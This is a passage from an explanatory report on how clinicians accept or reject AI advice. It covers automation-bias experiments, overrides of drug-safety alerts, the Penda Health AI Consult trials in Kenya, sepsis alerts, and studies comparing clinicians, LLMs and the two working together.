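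Neither experiment had a group that saw the same labels without being told that an AI had assigned them. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier version with members of the public, which did not present the classification as AI-based. People may therefore defer to any official-looking classification, as may also be the case in Gaube and colleagues' study, which gave the same advice two different labels. Consistent with this explanation, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this AI was predicted how they treated patients in the first experiment.

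### Studies that found less deference

Dermatologists seem to have been harder to sway. Küper and colleagues (2025) tested 223 of them on classifying skin images. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) summarizes the study and reports that the dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice, but on the whole relied little on the AI and a great deal on themselves. They were specialists working in their own field, which may explain some of the difference.

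Rosbach and colleagues also found that participants were reluctant to follow the AI. They recruited 28 pathology professionals, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The participants worked alone first and repeated the task two weeks later with a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one type of DNA test requires. In 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of 25% only 67 times. The switch made their answer correct 29 times and incorrect 38 times.

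Those 38 harmful switches make up 7% of the 560 assisted estimates, in line with the range in Goddard and colleagues' review. This percentage doesn't measure how often pathologists follow a wrong output, because the total also includes estimates in which the AI was right and those in which the pathologist was wrong from the start.

In a Swedish study of ear infections, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of children's eardrums, first alone and then with probabilities from an invented AI. The probabilities favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the advice, but on the three photographs where it was wrong, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%.

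In 322 of 5,439 readings, participants made a correct diagnosis alone and then saw wrong advice. They switched to a wrong diagnosis in 174 of these readings, or 54%. Those 174 are only 3% of all readings, but the 3% figure makes wrong advice seem almost harmless because its total includes readings where the first diagnosis was already wrong or the advice was correct.

The AI did not cause all of those changes. When its advice agreed with a participant's correct diagnosis, the participant still switched to a wrong one 9% of the time. People sometimes judge the same photograph differently the second time they see it, and they probably do so more often when it is difficult. The three photographs with wrong advice were difficult, since participants working alone did much worse on them than on the other 18.

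### Distrusting advice but accepting it anyway

If clinicians could sense when an output was wrong, their trust ratings might be enough to identify the dangerous cases. Choudhury and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 59 registered nurses and nine physicians. Each participant read 21 short cases with LLM-written recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it had been correct and gained or lost points.

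Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), compared with about 84% of the correct ones. The combined trust rating was also lower for wrong recommendations, by about 0.8 points on average.

The averages show that a hospital can't assume its staff will reject bad advice just because they trust it less. A clinician may doubt the advice but have no better idea, or may find it too hard to check. The averages don't prove that individual nurses recognized a recommendation as wrong and accepted it anyway, because some may have spotted the error and rejected the advice while others noticed nothing.

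The study had no round without AI, so it can't separate errors caused by the advice from errors participants would have made without it. Participants also had only two choices, whereas intensive care clinicians in an earlier study cited by Choudhury and colleagues often accepted part of an AI treatment recommendation, rejected another part or delayed acting on it.

### What makes wrong acceptance more likely

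Experience usually makes clinicians less likely to follow wrong AI advice, but it does not fully protect them. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Among the pathologists, each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, for example) was associated with slightly lower reliance on the AI.

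Hedman and colleagues state that incorrect suggestions did not mislead their most experienced doctors. Their own figures for the three photographs with wrong advice point the other way:

| Experience | Correct alone | Correct with wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

Wrong advice lowered the most experienced doctors' accuracy by 20 percentage points, slightly more than any other group's. They were still the most accurate group with wrong advice, but mainly because they had been the most accurate without it. They kept about two-thirds of their correct answers, while the students kept about half. With 34 doctors and three photographs, the study was too small to show which group was more resistant to wrong advice.

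A smaller study, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found a starker contrast. It gave 21 clinicians real case records of children, some with an AI's suggestion on whether the child had autism. When the suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time and trainees were never right. But these percentages come from only about ten decisions in total.

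Skill can be a disadvantage. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes a reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without older computer aids. With the aid, the 44 less skilled readers found slightly more of the easy cancers, but the six most skilled found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult ones. Skilled readers have more to lose because they can find cancers that the software does not mark.

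Pathologists relied more on the AI under time pressure, but there is no good evidence that they adopted its errors more often. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition. In those cases, participants' final estimates were on average 19 percentage points from the truth without the countdown and 28 with it, but there were too few cases for a proper statistical test. A countdown also does not closely reproduce the pressure of a long list of waiting cases.

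Clinicians seem to defer more when an output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports this as a general finding. A likely reason, according to Sánchez, is that a radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, whereas checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making it. Sánchez notes that no trial has tested this explanation. Choudhury and colleagues found one sign of it in an exploratory analysis, in which participants' trust differed less between correct and wrong advice when they thought a case was difficult.

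Fluent writing may make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice, since an LLM can present a wrong diagnosis in the confident tone of a good consultant. Sánchez calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The closest evidence is in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which describes an experiment with doctors and members of the public. Physicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, especially when an LLM's explanation came first. This result doesn't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of seeing the AI's output first. To isolate fluency, researchers would have to give some doctors a wrong diagnosis in polished prose and others the same diagnosis as a bare label.

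### From vignettes to practice

The planted errors in these experiments were far more common than errors should be in a tool that hospitals use. The advice was wrong for 14% of Hedman and colleagues' photographs, 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' main set of mammograms and about half of Choudhury and colleagues' cases. Researchers need such high rates to keep their studies manageable. If a mammography tool were wrong in 2% of cases, each radiologist would have to read about 600 images to see the 12 errors that Dratsch and colleagues included in 40.

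Because the AI error rates in experiments are high, how often clinicians accept wrong advice overall is a poor guide to practice. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, clinicians accepted wrong advice in 26% of all decisions. If the same clinicians accepted half the errors from a tool that was wrong 2% of the time, the figure would be 1%.

Their acceptance rate might not stay at half, though. Participants who keep seeing errors have good reason to become wary, especially if they learn the correct answer after each case. Clinicians who use a reliable tool see few errors, so they may develop automation complacency. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, this complacency is worst when clinicians are also handling several tasks and near the end of a shift. The experiments may therefore underestimate the risk that clinicians will follow wrong advice.

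Other features of the experiments push the estimate up. A participant given a paragraph of text can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. Doctors who could do those things might catch more of the errors. A wrong answer in an experiment also harms no one. The experiments show that wrong advice can change clinicians' decisions, and they allow comparisons between groups under the same conditions, but they can't establish how often clinicians on a hospital ward accept wrong advice.

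Evidence from real care is scarce, and the clearest example involves software that long predates LLMs. Programs that interpret electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) sometimes report atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, in patients who do not have it. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted this mistaken diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the patient received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent blood clots.

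## How often do clinicians reject AI advice that is right, and are patients harmed?

Hospital software logs every warning that a clinician dismisses, so there is far more evidence from real care on rejected advice than on wrongly accepted advice. The longest record comes from drug-safety alerts, which appear when a doctor prescribes something that may interact with another drug, trigger a known allergy or exceed a safe dose. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and use no AI, but clinicians can follow or override them, just as they can with AI advice.

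### Drug-safety alerts

Clinicians override most drug-safety alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the research on interaction alerts and found an average override rate of 79.8%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of all kinds of drug alerts, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

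Many of these overrides were reasonable. In most of the 23 studies, pharmacists or doctors went back through patients' records and judged whether each override was appropriate. Their verdicts depended heavily on the kind of alert, as in a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues that Poly and colleagues include. The last column below multiplies the override rate by the share of inappropriate overrides:

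| Kind of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts, a difference that could not be seen from the override rate alone.

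Results also vary between studies of the same kind of alert. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of interaction alert overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of US primary care practices, reported a share of 68%, even though the 496 overrides it sampled came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Some of this variation is probably due to differences in how strict the reviewers were.

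An override can be appropriate even when the alert is correct. Two drugs may interact, but the doctor may know that the patient has taken both safely for years, or may plan extra blood tests. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons doctors give for overriding. Some doctors also act on a warning after dismissing it, which is still logged as an override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes how physicians may click past an alert and later stop one of the drugs or order a heart tracing.

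There is some evidence that inappropriate overrides harm patients. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Part of that gap may arise because reviewers are more likely to call an override inappropriate when the patient was already at high risk.

Controlled studies give less reason to think that heeding more alerts would prevent much harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The estimated odds of these interactions were 14% lower with alerts, with a confidence interval from 44% lower to 34% higher. Clinicians may have overridden the alerts that mattered,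 or most alerts may have warned of harms too rare to measure. Few studies could settle this, since only five of the 44 in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review measured clinical outcomes.

### How alert fatigue develops

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' attention to warnings after they have seen too many. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes two possible mechanisms. In cognitive overload, a busy clinician has too little attention left to sort useful alerts from useless ones. In desensitization, a clinician stops noticing an alert because she has seen it many times. A hospital should cut the total number of alerts or the workload if overload is the main cause, but removing repeated alerts may be enough if the main cause is desensitization.

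False alarms can also make overriding a habit, so clinicians miss the true alerts among them, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Suppose 95 of every 100 alerts on a ward need no action. A doctor who dismisses all 100 unread is right 95 times and saves time on each. She may never hear about harm from the other five, because it may appear weeks later or at another hospital, so her own experience gives her little reason to stop.

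Even a correct and relevant alert can come at the wrong moment. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one clinician described prompts to update a patient's resuscitation status. They appeared when the clinician opened the chart for another reason, so they had to wait.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Some of the most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to LLM advice in real care comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has trained for about three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on the clinician's notes.

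In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. They rated 86% of the AI's responses as helpful and found a potentially harmful recommendation in 7.8%. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of consultations. In 362 consultations (25%), they continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI.

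In the same review, clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice but 58% of the harmful advice. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that clinicians preferred bad advice. Beneficial advice counted as acted on only if the clinician's changes reduced a risk to the patient, whereas harmful advice counted if it matched the final notes. The researchers audited the outputs that reviewers had flagged as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, so reluctance to change a plan could lower the first percentage and raise the second. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

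Penda released a redesigned version in January 2025. It runs in the background and checks the notes each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It then returns one of three colours:

- **Green:** the AI has no concerns, and a tick appears.
- **Yellow:** the AI has moderate concerns, and a bell appears that the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** the AI has found a possible safety-critical problem, and a pop-up appears. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to change anything.

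Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described one yellow alert in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but the alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest are seldom wrong. So much of the advice she passes over is probably correct but unneeded, and too much unneeded advice can cause alert fatigue. During early testing, Penda relaxed the threshold for red alerts because they appeared too often when parts of a patient's history were missing.

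### What happened when Penda pushed clinicians to respond

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians the new version. For the other half, the AI recorded alerts that nobody could see. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

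Penda tracked how many visits clinicians "left in red", meaning the AI's last output on at least one part of the visit was still red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the next output is usually yellow or green. At first, clinicians left 35% to 40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the alerts, so the alerts were changing very little. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound.

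From March, managers and respected colleagues explained the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their left-in-red rates compared with their peers'. Engineers had also fixed delays that made some alerts arrive too late. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

To find out whether care improved, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors, and for most kinds of error the difference was larger after the push began:

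| Kind of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

This pattern suggests that clinicians had been losing much of the benefit by ignoring sound alerts, but it doesn't prove it, because by March they also had more practice and a faster tool. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, so errors were still common.

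Clinicians may have been right to override the AI in some of the visits left in red. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of the visits where the treatment output was still red, compared with 34% of those where it was green. In about a third of the red visits, the AI flagged a serious error that the physicians did not find. Two physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed.

A clinician whose manager is watching the rate might also write fuller notes just to turn an alert green, without treating the patient any differently. Notes did become longer in the AI group, and the physicians had only the notes to judge by. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

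### Did harm follow ignored alerts?

Penda's staff filed 12 patient-safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group. In three of those seven, the AI had issued red or yellow alerts that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them.

One of the three patients was an infant who died after arriving with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The AI had produced several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician saw them. The death happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear and Penda was not yet recording who had acknowledged them. The software may have failed to show the alerts, in which case the clinician did not reject them.

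In three of the five reports from the group without the tool, the silent AI had produced red alerts that might have prevented the lapse. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, also died. In three other reports from the AI group, the tool failed to suggest a safer course. The remaining three involved missing information or a patient who left early. None of the 12 reports described AI advice that created a new danger.

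These cases make it plausible that ignored alerts harm patients, but they can't show how often. Staff file a report only when they notice a problem. Reviewers can't observe what would have happened if the clinician had followed the alert, and those who know that the patient died may overestimate how much following it would have changed.

### The randomised trial

Soon afterwards, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested patients' outcomes more rigorously in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025, and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and death. A panel of family physicians judged each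 case without knowing which group the clinician was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), although the raw failure rate was slightly higher.

The two results can point in opposite directions because the adjusted figure allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The researchers had randomised clinicians and not patients, and some clinics ended up with very uneven groups. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

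| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Failures are a quarter less common with the AI at each clinic. They are more common with the AI overall only because most of its patients came from the clinic where failures are frequent. This pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, is a likely explanation for the trial's result, but it has not been established because Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The estimated effect favoured the AI in 14 of the trial's 16 clinics.

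Even the adjusted result is compatible with no benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer and one more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily miss a smaller gain. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group went to hospital or died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI.

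The trial tested AI advice that clinicians were free to ignore. Its weak result could mean that clinicians rejected too much good advice, or that treatment mostly fails for reasons that better advice can't change, such as patients not taking their medicine. The main result can't distinguish between these explanations, because the trial compared patients whose clinicians had the tool with patients whose clinicians didn't, regardless of whether the clinicians followed its advice.

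### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The physician panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 91.8% of the outputs as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored or rejected the other 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

That last percentage is easy to misread as the share of overrides that were wrong. It actually covers all three responses, including decisions to follow the AI. The flow diagram that Agweyu and colleagues published makes it possible to separate them:

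| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified | Share not justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 | 8% |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 | 85% |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 | 214 | 92% |
| All responses | 1,000 | 284 | 716 | 72% |

Of the 716 unjustified decisions, 214 were outright rejections and 487 were partial adherence. The most common problem was therefore that clinicians followed some of the advice but left out something the panel thought mattered. A study that recorded only "accepted" or "overridden" would have missed this or misclassified all 573 partial responses.

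The diagram also shows that, of the 918 outputs the panel rated as safe or mostly safe, clinicians followed 180 fully and 532 partly, and did not follow 206 (22%). They did not follow 26 of the 82 weaker outputs (32%). Clinicians were only somewhat more likely to reject advice when it was poor.

Judging by the panel's verdicts, complete rejection did far more harm than good, since only 18 of 232 rejections were justified. But the panel worked from written records and had seen the AI's advice, which may have influenced its judgment. The clinical officer saw the patient in person and may have known that the patient could not afford a test or had already had it elsewhere. Some red alerts also concern gaps in the notes, such as missing vital signs, so a clinician could "reject" one by taking a measurement but not entering it. The percentages cover only red alerts, not all of AI Consult's advice.

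### Sepsis alerts and the problem of comparing patients

Harm from ignored alerts is easier to detect in sepsis, because sepsis kills many more patients and treatment delays affect outcomes. The main evidence comes from two 2022 papers on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model that monitored patients at five US hospitals. Henry and colleagues reported that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those as sepsis. Many of the dismissals were presumably right, since patients without sepsis can also trigger alerts.

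Adams and colleagues studied only correct alerts, following 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Earlier antibiotics could explain the difference, since Henry and colleagues found that the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter after prompt confirmation.

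If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, wrongly dismissing or missing these alerts would lead to about one extra death for every 30 patients. But nobody assigned clinicians at random to respond quickly or slowly, and the patients may have differed from the start. A doctor would confirm the alert at once for a patient with a high fever and an obvious chest infection. The doctor would have good reason to hesitate over a patient with heart failure, cancer and no fever, and that patient would be more likely to die even with prompt treatment. Differences like this would exaggerate the benefit of a quick response.

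Sicker patients could also bias the comparison the other way. Doctors may respond fastest to people who are visibly collapsing, and many of those will die despite treatment, which would hide some of the benefit. Staffing matters too, because an unanswered alert may mean that the ward is overstretched and all care there is slow. Adams and colleagues could adjust for the vital signs and test results in the record, but not for everything a doctor saw at the bedside.

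Randomly showing alerts to some clinicians and hiding them from others, as Penda did, would remove most of these problems and show whether the alerts save lives. It would not measure the harm from rejecting alerts, because the clinicians who see them would still choose which patients' alerts to follow.

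## Does a clinician with AI decide better than either alone?

Evidence that AI improves clinicians' decisions doesn't establish complementarity, in which a clinician and an AI together do better than either alone. Suppose doctors working alone diagnose 70% of a set of cases correctly, an AI alone diagnoses 85%, and doctors using the AI diagnose 80%. The AI has made the doctors better, but they would have got more cases right by passing on its answers unchanged.

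If a clinician has to decide anyway, for example because she must examine the patient, a hospital only needs to know whether she decides better with the AI than without it. If the AI could decide alone, the hospital also needs to know whether she and the AI together decide better than the AI alone.

### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested both claims in a meta-analysis that statistically pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Some participants were doctors, and others were students or paid online workers.

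On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). A gain of that size would lift an average person above about 74% of those working without AI. But people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

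| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

One proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell which of the AI's answers to trust. For example, someone who knows birds will notice when the AI has confused two species. People who can't spot fake reviews have little basis for overruling an AI that can.

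Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because it measures them against whichever scored higher alone, the people or the AI. When the two are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. This probably explains little of the pairs' shortfall where the AI was well ahead.

A different objection is that participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after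 each decision.

The difference was clearest when the AI explained its outputs. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty around that figure includes zero. Explanations may help only people who can find out which explanations came with wrong answers. But only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no experiment had varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped the pairs.

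Clinicians often don't get such feedback, and even prompt feedback may not be enough if outcomes are noisy. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw each outcome immediately and still followed meaningless labels.

Studies confined to medicine have found results similar to those of the general meta-analysis. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones, perhaps because they had more to learn from the AI.

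There is much less evidence on LLMs. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without an LLM. They found ten eligible studies but could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with an LLM were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with either a large improvement or a large decline.

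The average gain was clearer for scores that combined diagnosis and management, at 4.9 percentage points (0.7 to 9.1), again from two studies. But Wang and colleagues also estimated that the result of a new study would probably fall between 32 points worse and 41 points better. Clinicians saved no time overall. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, clinicians with the LLM did not always beat it.

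### Two trials with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials that scored physicians with GPT-4, physicians without it, and GPT-4 alone. Physicians with GPT-4 scored far lower than GPT-4 alone in the first trial and matched it in the second.

The first, published in 2024, tested diagnosis. Fifty physicians worked on six written cases based on real patients, and half could consult GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, a result that epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describes as stark.

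The second trial, published in 2025, tested decisions about patient management, such as whether to start a drug or order another scan. It included 92 physicians and five cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored about one point higher than the physicians who used it, with a confidence interval from 9 points higher to 7 points lower.

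In diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than unaided physicians, but physicians who used it scored only 2 points higher. In management, GPT-4 alone scored about 7 points higher than unaided physicians, and physicians who used it closed nearly all of that gap. The gap in management was easier to close because it was smaller, but that doesn't explain why physicians gained more points there than in diagnosis.

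One possible reason is that a physician who thinks a patient has pneumonia must abandon that view to accept a different diagnosis, but when she is planning treatment, GPT-4 may suggest a blood test or a follow-up visit that she can add to her plan. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same distinction in their results, where combinations of people and AI fell short when people chose between fixed options but tended to do well when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image.

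Scoring may explain some of the gap in diagnosis. An LLM will write out every finding for and against each possibility, while a doctor may consider the same findings but write down half of them, so part of GPT-4's 92% could reflect fuller answers rather than better judgement. The researchers also wrote the prompts when GPT-4 worked alone, whereas the physicians had to write their own without training.

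Effort could matter too, since physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each management case than those without it. One trial used six cases and the other five, so different cases might have changed GPT-4's own score considerably. Goh and colleagues did not design the trials to separate these explanations.

Training is the easiest of them to test. The trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' later trial scored higher with error-free advice than the physicians using GPT-4 in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, but the two trials had different cases, physicians and models.

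### How AI alone now compares with physicians

Researchers have since tested stronger models on harder cases. In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview the records of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. According to Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*, the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases from the notes available at triage, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors.

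The doctors and the model worked from the same written records, so the doctors could not examine or question the patients. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) reports a case in which a patient with a blood clot in the lung got worse and the medical team suspected the medication wasn't working. The model identified a history of lupus, which can inflame the heart, and correctly suggested that as the cause. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, doubted it would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

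Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses a single language model to play a panel of doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and another argues against the leading one. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested an early version on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The AI or the physician then had to gather more information by asking questions and ordering tests until ready to commit to a diagnosis.

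A second language model had the case file and revealed only what the player asked for. If a player ordered a test that was not in the file, this model generated a result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians checked 508 of its responses and found possible problems in eight. A third model graded the final diagnosis, and its grades usually matched those of physicians who graded the same answers.

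The 21 physicians in that study could not use search engines or language models, because the published answers were online. They were right in 20% of cases. Microsoft answered part of this objection in *Science* in October 2026, when it let physicians use reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the new results, which also cover a second set of cases from emergency departments:

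| AI system | Cases | What the physicians had | AI correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 76 emergency patients, at triage | The same records as the AI | 67% | 55% and 50% |
| MAI-DxO (2025) | NEJM cases | Answers to their own questions, no outside help | 80% | 20% |
| MAI-DxO (2026) | 304 NEJM cases | Answers to their own questions, reference materials | 83.2% | 36.1% |
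| MAI-DxO (2026) | 325 emergency patients | Answers to their own questions, reference materials | 80.3% | 46.8% |

Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from the underlying model. In UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the NEJM cases with a short prompt, and Microsoft's system added only about four points. The physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone. In practice, specialists or whole teams would handle such cases, and an AI that beats a lone generalist may still do worse than they would.

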